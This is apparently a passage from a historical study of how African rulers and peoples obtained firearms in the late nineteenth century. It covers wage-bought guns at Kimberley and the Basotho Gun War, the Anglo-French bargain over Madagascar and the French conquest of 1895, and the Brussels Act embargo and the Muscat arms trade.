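Samori then headed west towards Liberia, where he had allies among the Toma. On 29 September 1898 a small French force under Captain Gouraud surprised his camp at Guélémou and captured him. Earlier that month British troops had confronted Marchand's French expedition at Fashoda, but that dispute was over the Nile valley. Britain had refused Samori protection when he still controlled the road to Freetown, and after the fighting at Wa it had even less reason to want him to survive.

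## Guns earned as wages inside one empire: Kimberley and Basutoland

In the 1870s African men worked in the diamond diggings at Kimberley, saved their pay and walked home with guns. Rivalry between empires explains very little of this trade, though it could explain part of Samori's supply, since he bought his rifles in a British colony while he was fighting France. The diggings lay in Griqualand West, which Britain annexed in October 1871, and the dealers who sold the guns paid tax to a British administration. The men had money to buy guns because diggers competed with one another for workers.

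### Working for a gun

Sieborger (1975), in *The Recruitment and Organisation of African Labour for the Kimberley Diamond Mines*, reconstructs wages from newspapers, travellers' books and official returns. In 1871–72 diggers paid workers between 5s and 7s 6d a week, usually with food. Within about a year 10s was normal and some men earned 15s. These were reputedly the highest wages in southern Africa, and some men from the far north walked nearly 600 miles for them and arrived too weak to work. Of roughly 9,200 workers who registered between August and October 1872, more than two-thirds were men whom officials called "Mahawas", mostly Pedi from the north-eastern Transvaal.

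The ordinary gun on sale was a single-barrelled, smooth-bore muzzle-loader that cost £5 or £6. At 10s a week, a £6 gun cost twelve weeks' full pay, and Sieborger estimates that a man had to stay at least four months to save for one. J. B. Currey, the province's colonial secretary, said that an old army musket worth less than £2 in Cape Town sold for £4 to £6 at the diggings. A man could often buy a gun from a trader nearer home, but only if he had cattle and was willing to part with them.

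Frederick Ingle, who dug at Kimberley until 1874, recalled thirty years later that the first workers had come for wire, knives and hatchets. Then guns went on sale in 1872, and within six months labour was pouring in. The Kalanga, who lived north of the Limpopo river, wanted to arm themselves against the Ndebele, who ruled them. In August 1873 the Pedi ruler Sekhukhune agreed to supply workers through a trader named John Edwards in return for £1 from each man's wages. Two minor chiefs were to go to the diggings and approve a man's gun permit only after he had paid.

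Diggers paid their workers in cash, and the workers bought their own guns. A British general, Sir Arthur Cunynghame, wrote that diggers paid in firearms, but Sieborger finds no direct evidence of this.

In June 1872 about a hundred diggers signed a pledge to cut their workers' wages to 6s a week and pay them monthly, to make it harder for them to leave. A chief named Senyati, speaking for the workers, accepted the lower rate but refused monthly pay. Within a month the diggers of Dutoitspan, one of the four mines, were seriously short of labour. Wage cuts in 1876 held for a time, until so many men left that employers had to raise wages again. Departing workers also turned back others they met on the road. Like an agreement among suppliers, the employers' pledge was meant to deny the other side a better alternative, but it failed because any digger could break it and any worker could go home.

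### The permit rules

By law, a buyer needed a certificate from his employer and a magistrate's permit stating that he was a "fit and proper" person to have a gun. The diggers, as employers, could have ended the trade by refusing to sign the certificates, but they expected to lose their workers if they did. A digger who refused alone could lose his men to another who would sign. Magistrates were lax, and dealers often sold several guns first and collected the permits afterwards.

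In November 1873, men of the Hlubi chief Langalibalele killed three members of a colonial force in Natal. *The 1874 Trial of Langalibalele of the Amahlubi* (Carnelley, 2023) includes the Hlubi's purchase of guns from the diamond fields in the background to the clash. Natal colonists at the diggings, led by a Mr Ling, asked the government to stop selling arms to Africans. Ling, who chaired the diggers' committee, denied signing certificates for his own workers, though the registering clerk said he had. He admitted that his sons signed them.

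Richard Southey, the lieutenant-governor from January 1873 to August 1875, defended the trade. He thought that Africans would get guns anyway, so the province might as well collect the tax, and that a ban would drive workers away. He taxed each gun at £1, knowing that this would keep a buyer at work for two or three more weeks, but halved the tax after merchants protested. The Cape Colony and Natal also taxed guns, and neither wanted to lose the business to the other. When Natal asked the Cape to bring its gun laws into line, the Cape suggested that Natal double its duty.

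This rivalry between treasuries under one Crown was smaller than the one with the Boer republics across the border, the Orange Free State and the Transvaal. Both republics forbade Africans to own guns, and their officials and farmers seized many from workers on the way home. Around the end of 1872 a Free State patrol stopped a party of eighty Basotho and killed two of them. The historian J. A. Froude, whom the British colonial secretary had sent to South Africa, later accused Southey of arming African friends against the Boers.

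If Froude was right, rivalry between states armed the workers. Southey disliked the republics and once called the Free State "the enemy", so he may have worried less about their alarm than another governor would have. But Sieborger finds only a wish for labour in Southey's letters to Sekhukhune. The diggers who signed the certificates also wanted labour, and many of them were Boers.

### How many guns?

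Nobody seems to have kept a reliable count of the guns. Frederick Boyle, an English visitor whose book came out in 1873, thought dealers had already sold at least 10,000 good guns, and perhaps 20,000. In 1876 newspapers on the Cape's eastern frontier reported that Africans had acquired about 200,000 in a few years, according to Kotze's *Counter-Insurgency in the Cape Colony, 1872*. Froude wrote of half a million in four or five years.

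The length of workers' stays gives a rough upper limit on gun sales at Kimberley. Contemporaries put the workforce at 10,000 or more, which Sieborger suspects is too high. If 10,000 men each stayed four months, 30,000 would have gone home each year, or 150,000 in five years. Froude's figure is therefore impossible for Kimberley, even if every man bought a gun on every visit. The newspapers' figure also covered smuggling and sales at public works, where railway contractors let dealers sell guns to attract labour. But it appeared during a war scare and is probably much too high. Several tens of thousands of guns seems a reasonable guess for Kimberley, since not every man bought one and the trade declined after 1875.

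### The Peace Preservation Act

War between the Cape Colony and the Xhosa broke out on the eastern frontier in 1877, and at the end of that year the government prohibited gun sales to Africans at the diamond fields. Gun merchants complained that they were left with large stocks, but their complaints had little effect.

In 1878 the Cape parliament passed the Peace Preservation Act, usually called the Disarmament Act. It let the government name districts where nobody could keep a weapon without a licence. Owners had to hand in unlicensed weapons for compensation, and anyone who kept one risked a fine of up to £500 or seven years in prison. Licences were for "fit and proper persons", a phrase that at Kimberley had covered almost any man with an employer's signature. Under the Act, Kotze writes, whites generally assumed that no black person qualified. According to Storey, the governor, Sir Bartle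 Frere, argued that carrying arms was "entirely superfluous" where police protected the unarmed.

By February 1880 people in the first districts had surrendered 10,860 rifles and 15,764 spears for £31,076. Even if none of that money was for the spears, it came to less than £3 a rifle, about half the price of an ordinary gun at Kimberley. Most of those who obeyed were loyal to the government, such as the Mfengu, who had fought on the Cape's side against the Xhosa.

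Griqualand West adopted the Act in 1879, and nobody in its legislative council seems to have objected. The diggers' great fear, that the mines would empty without guns, was mistaken. Ingle noticed some drop in labour but no real inconvenience. More than 6,000 men registered each month from 1878 to 1880.

Employers went on competing for workers after the ban. In 1880 and early 1881, when few new men arrived, wages reached 35s to 40s a week. A man could have earned the price of a £6 gun in less than a month, but he could no longer buy one legally. Africans had been able to buy guns because employers competed for their labour and dealers competed for their custom, but only while the government allowed the sales. When Italy stopped selling to Menelik, his French suppliers could continue because Italy had no authority over them. The Kimberley dealers were all under one administration, so when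 it closed the trade, none of them could legally continue. Smuggling went on, and in 1879 officials heard that Natal merchants were selling guns illegally in what is now Botswana.

The competition for labour itself ended later, because companies began confining their workers and the mines came under one owner. *Kimberley's Closed Compounds* dates the first closed compound, where a company confined workers for the length of their contracts, to April 1885. By March 1889 De Beers controlled all four mines.

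### The Gun War

The Cape had governed Basutoland since 1871, and Basotho men had worked at the diggings from the beginning. On 6 April 1880 the Cape's prime minister, Gordon Sprigg, extended the Act to the Basotho by proclamation. A Basotho delegation went to Cape Town to ask the government to "let disarmament sleep" and saw parliament vote down a motion against the proclamation. Most of the members who supported disarmament came from the eastern districts, where settlers feared another frontier war. Sprigg only postponed the deadline to 21 July.

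When the day came, most of the Basotho kept their guns, and by the end of July the Cape had lost control of the country. Sprigg sent the Cape Mounted Riflemen, the colony's small permanent force, hoping their arrival would bring the chiefs to terms. Fighting began near the town of Mafeteng in September. The colonial troops held Hlotse, Maseru and Mafeteng, and Kotze says they never lost a battle. But they could not break out and defeat the Basotho, and their morale sank.

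One reason was that the rebellion spread. In October, Basotho and Mpondomise communities south of the Drakensberg mountains rose, and an Mpondomise chief, Mhlontlo, had a magistrate killed just after the magistrate had brought him a wagonload of guns to use against the rebels. By the end of the year the Cape had 9,586 men, three-quarters of them African, in the Transkei, the country between the Cape and Natal, and could not use them in Basutoland. The Cape had also disarmed some of its allies, and when a magistrate tried to raise a Mfengu force, the men were reluctant because they had handed in their weapons.

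The Basotho were also well armed. Sieborger cites the view that their rifles were better than the Cape forces' Sniders. Officials in Basutoland said these rifles had come from Kimberley, but they had some reason to blame another province. Sieborger points out that no account of the Kimberley trade mentions large sales of breechloaders, and that Boers sold their old Sniders to the Basotho when they got newer guns. The Basotho may still have bought some of those guns with money from the mines.

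Sprigg gave up his aim of an unconditional surrender and tried to negotiate, but the talks dragged on and he resigned in May 1881. Leading chiefs refused a settlement proposed by the new governor, Sir Hercules Robinson. Sprigg's successor, Thomas Scanlen, withdrew the disarmament proclamation in 1882 without winning the chiefs over and then asked Britain to take the country back. Direct British rule began on 18 March 1884.

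### London and the Cape

In 1880 the colonial side was divided, but the division was within one empire. A new British government had recalled Frere, who wholeheartedly supported Sprigg. The acting governor, General Henry Clifford, disapproved of Sprigg's policy and advised London that "no Imperial Troops may be allowed to take part". The War Office agreed and made no exceptions.

This refusal probably mattered a great deal. British regulars had helped the Cape defeat the Xhosa in 1878. Many of Sekhukhune's Pedi had also carried guns home from the diggings, and the Pedi had held out against the Transvaal in 1876, but British troops took their capital in 1879. The next year the Basotho held off a colonial army that had no imperial troops. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the Cape would very likely have done no worse with several British battalions.

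London had not taken the Basotho's side over guns, however. In 1874 the British colonial secretary, Lord Carnarvon, wanted an inquiry into the Kimberley trade, while the local administration defended it. The quarrel of 1880 was largely about who should pay for colonial wars. Britain had been trying since 1850 to cut the cost of garrisons in its self-governing colonies, and in January 1878 it had warned the Cape not to count on British troops in future.

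The division between London and the Cape also gave the Basotho no leverage over the supply of arms, since London did not offer them guns that the Cape refused to supply. It did give them a weaker opponent and, later, another ruler. Britain took Basutoland back only after the Cape had fought the Basotho without success and asked to give up the territory. The Basotho's guns did not make them independent, but they made it too expensive for the Cape to govern Basutoland against its people's will.

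## A bargain between rivals: Madagascar and the agreement of 1890

In August 1890 Britain recognised a French protectorate over Madagascar, and France recognised a British protectorate over Zanzibar. Rival powers can settle a quarrel this way, by recognising each other's claims to countries that belong to neither of them. Each gives up little, because neither loses land that it governs. For the ruler of such a country, the exchange works like an agreement between suppliers, since he loses the strong state that had most reason to help him against its rival. French troops took the Malagasy capital in 1895.

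Such an exchange is easiest when the two powers value the two countries differently. In Siam both cared about the Menam valley, so in 1896 they agreed to stay out of it. Britain had cared about Madagascar because British ships passed it on the way to India, but the island lost much of that importance when the Suez Canal opened in 1869 (Sethia 1981, *British Colonial Policy and the Decision to Abandon Madagascar to the French*).

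### A friend with little at stake

The Merina of the central highlands, whom Europeans usually called Hova, had built their kingdom with British help. Under a treaty of 1817, in force from 1820, Radama I banned the export of slaves. In return Britain recognised him as king of all Madagascar, though he ruled only a small part of it. According to Campbell's *An Economic History of Imperial Madagascar, 1750-1895*, Britain also promised him military and technical aid to conquer the rest.

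The kingdom also tried to make its own weapons. By 1836 it had an industrial centre whose products ranged from cannon to glass. But the workers were unpaid conscripts, and many ran away or sabotaged the machines. The experiment had failed by the mid-1850s, according to the French edition of Campbell's introduction (Indian Ocean World Centre, 2026).

Rainilaiarivony, prime minister from 1864, became a Protestant in 1869 together with the queen, and British missionaries ran many of the kingdom's schools. Esoavelomandroso (2021), in *Madagascar de 1880 à 1939*, argues that he sought support from every power and grew close to Britain only because Britain, unlike France, did not want to colonise the island. Because Britain did not want the island, it also had little reason to fight for it.

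For a while Britain helped Rainilaiarivony against France. In July 1881 Rear Admiral Gore Jones visited the capital and urged the queen to extend her authority over the north-west coast, where France claimed rights under treaties with Sakalava chiefs. He told London that this would "shut up the French claims of sovereignty" to any part of the island. In June 1882 a French captain removed the Merina flags from the coast, and that autumn Rainilaiarivony's envoys went to Europe for help.

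According to Sethia, British policy changed in October 1882, just before the envoys reached London. On 7 October Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, told France that Britain regarded the queen as absolute monarch of the whole island, apart from two small French possessions. On 27 October he and three other ministers decided "to put no difficulty in the way of the French". Britain had just occupied Egypt, which infuriated France, and the government did not want a second quarrel. A committee of missionary societies and members of Parliament pointed out that British trade with Madagascar was four times France's, but Granville would not go beyond friendly mediation.

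In December Lord Derby, who was about to join the Cabinet, said publicly that if France was determined to seize part of the island, there was nothing for Britain to do. One of Granville's colleagues complained that Derby had let the French look at Granville's hand and "see how bad the cards were". The envoys' bargaining power in Paris depended on France believing that Britain might act, and Derby had greatly weakened that belief. The French foreign minister then rejected even mediation, and remarked that the English phrase "to press their good offices" could not be translated into acceptable French.

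The French navy bombarded the port of Majunga in May 1883, while the envoys were still abroad, and occupied Tamatave, on the east coast. Rainilaiarivony is credited with a bitter saying about pretending to quarrel "like the French and the English".

### Arms, officers and the treaty of 1885

Rainilaiarivony had already begun to raise money for weapons, which made him unpopular because his subjects bore the cost. Esoavelomandroso does not say how many weapons he bought. The kingdom also hired British officers. Military Sun Helmets' *The Malagasy Pith Helmet of the Merina Kingdom*, an article by collectors, describes how an Englishman, Willoughby, helped train the army and, with a Colonel Shervinton, gave it a European-style officer corps.

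Willoughby also asked the British government to support the kingdom, but the Foreign Office decided that a British subject could not represent a foreign state. He later fell out with his employers, and the Foreign Office file *Imprisonment of General Willoughby by the Malagasy Authorities* (1887–88) collects the correspondence. Willoughby and Shervinton brought experience, but they had no government behind them and, unlike Abdur Rahman's foreign engineers, no machines.

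Neither side won the war. France needed its troops in Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, and its blockade was damaging the Malagasy economy. On 17 December 1885 the two sides signed a treaty that gave France the right to represent Madagascar in all its foreign relations, a resident-general in the capital with a military escort, the harbour of Diego Suarez and ten million francs. When Charles de Freycinet, the French foreign minister, read out a telegram with the reported terms in Paris, The Spectator thought it was a fabrication, reasoning that nobody had recently attacked the Malagasy, let alone defeated them.

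The treaty did not contain the word "protectorate", and it recognised the queen as sovereign of the whole island. Before ratifying it, Rainilaiarivony obtained a letter from the French negotiators, dated 9 January 1886, that defined the resident's powers and limited the size of his escort and the land around Diego Suarez. The French government never accepted this appendix. The French and Malagasy texts of the treaty also differed. According to Schmidt's *Prelude to Intervention* (1972), the Malagasy took theirs to preserve the queen's right to deal with foreign powers that had representatives on the island. Italy and Menelik later had a similar quarrel over two versions of a treaty.

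The dispute came to centre on the exequatur, the document by which a government permits a foreign consul to work in its country. If the French resident-general issued it instead of Rainilaiarivony, Madagascar was a protectorate rather than an independent state. In 1887 the Malagasy government granted one directly to the British consul and refused to grant one to the American consul through the French resident. Britain had not recognised the French treaty, and France had assured it that Britain's own treaty with the queen still stood, as a minister told the Commons in February 1886, according to Hansard. Rainilaiarivony could still use British recognition, although he could not expect British troops.

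Paying France took much of the kingdom's income and left less for arms. The government borrowed the money from a Paris bank and pledged the customs revenue of six ports, where agents chosen by the bank oversaw collection. Those agents were well placed to see what came through the main harbours.

### The exchange in Parliament

On 1 July 1890 Germany agreed to accept a British protectorate over Zanzibar in return for the North Sea island of Heligoland. France objected because it and Britain had promised in 1862 to respect the independence of Zanzibar's sultan, and the French believed that this gave them a veto over any protectorate there. Britain disagreed, but Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wanted the point settled. On 5 August he and the French ambassador signed declarations in which France recognised the British protectorate over Zanzibar and Britain recognised a French one over Madagascar.

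Ministers told Parliament little beforehand. On 7 August Colonel Sandys asked in the Commons whether Britain was giving up its right to deal directly with the Hova in return for concessions in Zanzibar. Sir James Fergusson, the Foreign Office minister, replied that France had governed the kingdom's foreign relations by treaty since 1885, according to Hansard. His reply was misleading, since Salisbury told the Lords four days later that Britain had not previously recognised that treaty.

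Salisbury thought people had overrated the agreement. Each government, he said, had been in an ambiguous position on one of the two islands, and the exchange put both "on a more regular footing" without "much practical effect one way or the other". British consuls in Madagascar would now apply for their exequaturs through the French resident. The declaration guaranteed religious freedom and the existing rights of British subjects, but it contained no guarantee for the Malagasy queen's government.

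The bargain also covered West Africa, where the two powers drew a line from the Niger to Lake Chad. According to Hansard, Salisbury joked that France's share was what farmers would call "very light" land, meaning the Sahara. The agreement did not deal with weapons, which the powers had addressed separately that summer in the Brussels Act.

### The expedition of 1895

France did not enforce its new rights for four years. In 1894 it sent Le Myre de Vilers, a former resident-general, with a draft treaty for a real protectorate. Rainilaiarivony refused it, and the French parliament voted for war by a large majority.

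The kingdom now hurried to buy weapons and ammunition, in efforts that Esoavelomandroso describes as improvised and disorderly. Shervinton left before the fighting was over. The Evening Post's *Madagascar* reports that in London in August 1895 he said he had asked for 20,000 fully armed and equipped men, and that the authorities had delayed until it was useless. He claimed that he could otherwise have stopped the French easily. He had a reputation to protect, but his request suggests that even in 1895 the kingdom lacked 20,000 soldiers who were ready to fight a European army.

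Britain stayed neutral in a way that helped France. According to a May 1895 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, when critics objected that British-owned ships were serving the French expedition, the British government answered that this did not affect its neutrality.

Rainilaiarivony relied largely on geography for defence. In *Labour and the transport problem in imperial Madagascar, 1810–1895* (2009), Campbell explains that the government deliberately left its roads undeveloped and trusted "Generals" Hazo and Tazo (forest and fever) to stop an invader. Forest and fever nearly stopped the French, who landed at Majunga with carts that needed a road. The soldiers had to build one through the marshes, where they caught fever and dysentery. By 20 August 4,000 men were down with fever, according to the Evening Post's *The French Expedition to Madagascar*. Three weeks later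 the New Zealand Herald's *The Madagascar War* reported an estimate of 3,000 deaths from disease. Death and sickness had reduced one regiment from 2,400 men to 54.

Military Sun Helmets puts the final French toll at about 5,000 of some 14,000 men. A Russian officer, Dmitrii Pfeifer, reported 6,000 deaths among 15,000, according to AfTeR, a University of Padua project on Russian writing about Africa. By either estimate, more than a third of the force died, and disease killed far more of them than the Malagasy army did.

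The queen's army did not exploit this and made no raids on the long French column or its supplies. Its soldiers built fortifications and abandoned them as soon as the French shelled or outflanked them. General Duchesne, the French commander, finally left his sick and carts behind and sent a light column ahead, which took the capital on 30 September 1895.

In January 1896 Queen Ranavalona accepted a declaration by which France took possession of the island. Afrolegends' *French Colonial Treaty in Madagascar* (2019) reproduces part of the text, which again gave France control of all external relations. This time France had an army in the capital to enforce it. France abolished the monarchy in February 1897.

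### How much did 1890 change?

One school of historians holds that Britain decided Madagascar's fate by giving France a free hand there in 1890, a view Campbell summarises but rejects. Sethia dates Britain's abandonment of Madagascar to 1882–83 and calls the later agreement a formality. Salisbury's speech supports Sethia, although he was defending a bargain that many in Britain disliked and had reason to make it sound unimportant.

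The war of 1883–85 makes it hard to treat either 1882 or 1890 as the turning point. Britain had already stood aside by then, yet France won only a treaty that the Malagasy could evade for ten years. Britain's recognition of the French protectorate in 1890 did not give France control either. After 1882 Rainilaiarivony mainly lost the hope of active British help, and in 1890 he lost the diplomatic recognition that had let him go on acting as the head of an independent government.

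Schmidt shows that the bargain did not end the quarrel between Britain and France. In 1891 and 1892 Madagascar was one of the main subjects of their colonial disputes, along with Egypt and Newfoundland. In June 1892 the French ambassador in London wrote that he had learned his foreign minister might be driven to break off relations with Britain. Schmidt concludes that the failure of diplomacy led inevitably to a military solution.

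The rivalry did not give Rainilaiarivony another chance, because the powers were arguing over British rights under French protection. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament asked in May 1892 about a report that the Malagasy would end their treaty with Britain if Britain let France try British subjects, but the Foreign Office had heard nothing to confirm it. Hansard also records a question early in 1895 about favours to French traders at the customs. There is no sign that Britain considered arming the queen. Menelik benefited from France's quarrel with Italy because France wanted Italy to fail in Ethiopia. By 1890, however, Britain no longer minded if France succeeded in Madagascar, provided that British merchants and missionaries kept their rights.

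The exchange also left private traders free to sell. Indian merchants, a German firm and a company from Natal traded with the independent west and south of the island, where the Sakalava and Bara used foreign guns first to resist the Merina and then, from the mid-1880s, to raid deep into Merina territory. Menelik largely controlled who got rifles in Shewa, but Rainilaiarivony's kingdom had never effectively ruled more than about a third of the island, so competing sellers also armed its enemies.

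### An army that would not fight

Campbell argues that the kingdom's internal collapse, more than French strength, explains the conquest. He mainly blames *fanompoana*, unpaid forced labour for the state. Officials took men from the rice fields at the wrong season, and harvests failed. From the mid-1880s the state also sent people to dig gold. Many ran away and joined brigand bands, which attacked the capital in 1890. The soldiers were also unpaid conscripts, and in 1895 they fled rather than fight.

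Esoavelomandroso describes much the same decay but gives France a larger part in causing it. Customs revenue did not cover the repayments on the loan of 1886, so the government imposed new taxes and demanded more labour, which drove more people to flee. Campbell agrees that conflict with France made the exploitation worse, though he traces the damage back to the 1820s. The kingdom's internal weakness was therefore partly a result of the earlier war, so it was not a wholly separate cause from French pressure.

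With a loyal army, the kingdom could plausibly have won the 1895 campaign, since so many of the invaders were sick and the rest depended on a single road. France might then have sent a second expedition. More rifles alone would probably not have been enough, because the soldiers had little wish to defend the government.

Many of the kingdom's subjects did fight once it had fallen. In November 1895 a rising began in the highlands. Its fighters, known as the Menalamba or "red shawls", armed themselves with deserters' weapons and guns bought from Indian and Creole merchants. They attacked the French, but also officials of the old government, churches and mission schools. *The Menalamba Revolt* (Shillington 2019) describes the dispute over their motives. Stephen Ellis stressed hostility to the state church, and added that peasants escaping Merina taxes joined the rebels. Campbell thinks the rebels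 attacked the missions because the missions recruited forced labour. The French had largely put down the rising by 1897, but parts of the south held out until 1904.

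## Embargoes and the suppliers who stayed outside them: the Brussels Act and the Persian Gulf

In July 1890, a month before Britain and France traded their claims to Madagascar and Zanzibar, they and fifteen other governments agreed to stop selling modern rifles to Africans across most of the continent. An embargo is a ban on selling or carrying arms to a place, imposed by one power or, as in this case, jointly by several. A joint embargo is a supplier agreement, like the exchange over Madagascar, but it works only if every supplier refuses to sell. A holdout is a supplier that stays outside an embargo, or signs it but does not enforce it, and so can sell to the customers the others turn away.

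### Why one holdout can be enough

Suppose five countries each sell 10,000 rifles a year in a region where all five have colonies, and each makes a profit of £1 a rifle. Because of these 50,000 rifles, each must spend £15,000 a year on extra soldiers. Each earns £10,000 and spends £15,000, so all five would be better off if they all stopped selling. If only some stop, the rest share the whole market of 50,000 rifles.

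| Countries still selling | Result for each seller | Result for each country that has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five | loses £5,000 | – |
| None | – | breaks even |
| One | gains £35,000 | loses £15,000 |
| Two | gains £10,000 | loses £15,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show how an embargo can fail even if every member would benefit from it. Once one country sells, the other four pay for soldiers and earn nothing. Any of them can turn a loss of £15,000 into a gain of £10,000 by selling too, and the rest have the same reason to do so.

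The four could pay the fifth to stop. Together they lose £60,000 a year while it gains £35,000, so any annual payment between those sums would leave all five better off. They could also raise its costs, for instance by capturing its rifles at sea. Britain used both methods in the Persian Gulf.

The example assumes that the holdout can supply everybody and that buyers can reach it. The holdout can supply rifles it does not make, because manufacturers in other countries will ship to it if it keeps a port open. The example also assumes that the rifles harm every power equally. Where they endanger only one power, the others have little reason to stop selling.

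For the buyer, a lone holdout is a source of rifles but not of leverage.

### The Brussels Act, article by article

The Brussels Act of 2 July 1890 was mainly a treaty against the slave trade. *General Act—Slave Trade*, the text the United States published, lists seventeen signatories, among them Persia, the Ottoman Empire and every European power with colonies in Africa. The only African ruler on the list was the sultan of Zanzibar, for whom a British and a German delegate signed.

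Article VIII of the Brussels Act banned imports of firearms, especially rifles and "improved weapons", and of powder, bullets and cartridges, between the 20th parallel north and the 22nd parallel south. The zone ran from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean and included islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. Ethiopia and Samori's state lay inside it. Kimberley and Basutoland were too far south, and Arabia was also outside it. The powers justified the ban by the use of guns in slave raiding and in wars between Africans. They limited it to what "the present state of their frontiers permits", which gave an excuse to any government that did not control its borders.

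Article IX covered the guns that a colonial government still allowed in. Importers had to leave them in a public warehouse at their own cost and risk, and officials could not release any rifle, breechloader or magazine gun, whole or in pieces, or its cartridges. A British translation printed in the London Gazette called these guns "arms of precision", a phrase British officials went on using for years.

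The Act made exceptions for the government's own forces, for people who could guarantee that they would not pass the weapon on, and for travellers whose governments vouched for them. Officials had to stamp each of these guns and issue a five-year licence. For general sale, dealers could withdraw only smooth-bore flintlocks and common "trade powder", and never for districts where the slave trade continued. So the Act left Africans free to buy a type of gun that European armies had given up about half a century earlier.

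Article X dealt with transit, the passage of arms through a port or territory that someone other than the buyer controls. A signatory on the coast had to let arms through to another signatory's inland possessions if the second signatory had no coast of its own there. The inland power had to declare that the arms were for its officials, for troops guarding missions and trading stations, or for people it named. The coastal power could still stop modern arms temporarily if it feared for its safety. Only signatories had these rights, so an independent inland ruler such as Menelik had no claim to transit.

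Each government was to punish offenders under its own laws. The articles on arms provided for no inspectors and no penalty against a government that did nothing. They were to run for twelve years and then renew every two years unless a signatory objected.

Enforcement therefore varied from port to port, even within British territory, and a missed cargo could undermine the ban as much as sales by a rival power. In Sierra Leone, British officials applied the ban against Samori's suppliers. In the Niger Coast Protectorate, 1,500 rifles reached the trading town of Brass, whose men attacked a Royal Niger Company station in January 1895. In March, according to Hansard, Sir Edward Grey told the Commons that the import broke the Act and that the government would investigate how the people there had obtained so many modern rifles.

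Djibouti was a more lasting gap in the embargo. France had signed the Act but went on letting arms for Menelik through the port. The British India Office's *Papers on British policy and the Arab movement* (1918) calls the Act "ineffectual". It ranks Djibouti second only to Muscat as a distributing centre and notes that the trade brought the local French administration considerable income.

### Muscat's free port

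The Persian Gulf lay outside the zone, so Britain had to arrange an embargo there one ruler at a time. Persia had banned arms imports in 1881, with little effect. Ozawa (2016), in *19世紀末ペルシア湾武器交易の性格*, a Japanese article on the character of the Gulf arms trade, attributes the failure partly to the tangled interests that members of the Persian government had in the profits.

The trade grew quickly in the 1890s. The *Gazetteer of the Persian Gulf* (Lorimer 1915), an official British handbook, estimates that Muscat imported 4,850 rifles in 1895–96 and 20,000 the following year. In 1897 dealers may have landed another 30,000 at the Persian port of Bushire. By 1898 British officials were sure that tribesmen from Afghanistan and India's north-west frontier were coming to the Gulf to buy.

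In 1897 Persia let British warships seize arms bound for its ports. In 1898 the sultan of Muscat banned arms exports to Persia and India and gave British ships the power to enforce the ban. Bahrain banned the trade in 1898, Kuwait in 1900, and the Trucial sheikhs, who ruled what is now the United Arab Emirates, in 1902.

On 24 January 1898 the British warship HMS *Lapwing* seized a cargo of arms from the steamer *Baluchistan* near Muscat. The shippers, Fracis, Times & Co., claimed on their insurance, but the insurers refused to pay because Persian law forbade the import. According to the India Office's *The Arms Traffic in the Persian Gulf* (1910), the English judge sided with the shippers, ruling that the way Persia administered its law meant there was no real ban.

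Muscat stayed open to imports because of its treaties, which the India Office's *Arms Traffic at Muskat* (1911) reprints. In 1833 the sultan had promised Americans that they could sell munitions "without any restriction whatever to the highest bidder" in all his ports except Zanzibar. His 1844 treaty with France forbade him to stop any vessel from importing or exporting any merchandise, and limited his duty to 5 per cent. Britain's own commercial treaty of 1891 guaranteed free imports. Britain and France had also promised to respect the sultan's independence, in an 1862 declaration that covered Zanzibar as well, and the India Office now wanted to get out of that promise too.

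The French merchant Goguyer set up in Muscat in March 1899. Lorimer reports that he told the leading Indian traders the British could not touch his exports, because he would send them in local sailing boats under the French flag. A firm from Odessa followed in 1903 and one from Djibouti in 1905. The Government of India wanted to approach France, the United States and the Netherlands about their treaties in 1902–03, but London thought this impossible while it was quarrelling with France over the flag. In October 1903 the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, informally suggested that the two governments get the sultan to expel Goguyer. According to the India Office, the French minister gave a guarded answer, and nothing came of it.

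Britain made an exception of its own the next year. Ibn Saud, the future founder of Saudi Arabia, got most of his weapons through Kuwait, while the Ottoman Empire supported his rival, Ibn Rashid. The British government wanted an embargo in the Gulf, but not one that would help the Ottoman side in Arabia, so in June 1904 it decided not to tighten the restrictions at Kuwait for the time being.

### Whose rifles, and who bought them

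Few of the rifles at Muscat came from French factories. The India Office took its figures from the Muscat customs and would not vouch for their accuracy.

| Country of manufacture | 1906–07 | 1907–08 | 1908–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 24,196 | 45,370 | 43,280 |
| Britain | 17,006 | 30,800 | 25,600 |
| France | 3,725 | 6,280 | 4,230 |
| Germany | – | 5,230 | 6,550 |
| Romania | – | – | 6,160 |
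| Total | 44,927 | 87,680 | 85,820 |

Belgium, which had hosted the conference of 1890, made about half the rifles. Britain was paying to stop the trade while British manufacturers supplied about a third of it. The Romanian rifles were surplus that the Romanian army had condemned. France contributed mostly through its treaty, which stopped the sultan from closing the port to anyone's rifles.

French dealers also had a large share of the business in Muscat. In March 1911 the British agent there estimated the stocks of Martini-Metfords, which were single-shot .303-inch rifles. His list, printed in the India Office's *Arms Traffic* (1911), shows Goguyer's firm holding 1,500 of about 2,900.

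Hardly any of the rifles stayed in Oman. Boats carried them across to Makran, the desert coast of south-eastern Persia, where Baluch tribesmen kept some and Afghan caravans collected others. The India Office recorded exports to Makran rising from 3,175 rifles in 1906 to 35,520 in 1908, though the destination of many other rifles is unknown. A press report in Papers Past puts Afghan purchases at about 3,000 in 1907, over 10,000 in 1908 and 20,000 in 1909. *Arms and Afghans in Makrān* (1986), a study based on British archives, describes caravans with as many as 800 armed guards. It also cites a British military intelligence estimate that by 1907 more than a quarter of the frontier tribesmen had a modern rifle.

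The trade was very profitable. In 1909 a Martini-Metford with 100 cartridges cost around 40 rupees at Muscat, according to the price lists in *Masqat Arms Traffic* (Malleson, 1909), an intelligence report compiled from secret agents' accounts. The crossing to Persia added about one rupee and the journey inland about 20. Before the navy intervened, the rifle sold at the Khyber Pass for 250 rupees, about four times the trader's outlay of 61, although he also had to allow for losses on the way. One of Malleson's agents heard that the traders expected a net profit of 200 per cent in the 1908–09 season.

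A small embargo had already failed in 1908, when the British India Steam Navigation Company tried to keep Afghan buyers from travelling to Muscat on its ships. The buyers took a rival company's steamers, or sailed with British India to another Gulf port and finished the journey in a local boat.

### The conference of 1908–09

Britain tried to bring the Gulf into the Brussels system at a new arms conference in Brussels in 1908 and 1909. The Americans and the Dutch were willing to give up their treaty rights at Muscat if the other treaty powers did the same, but France was not.

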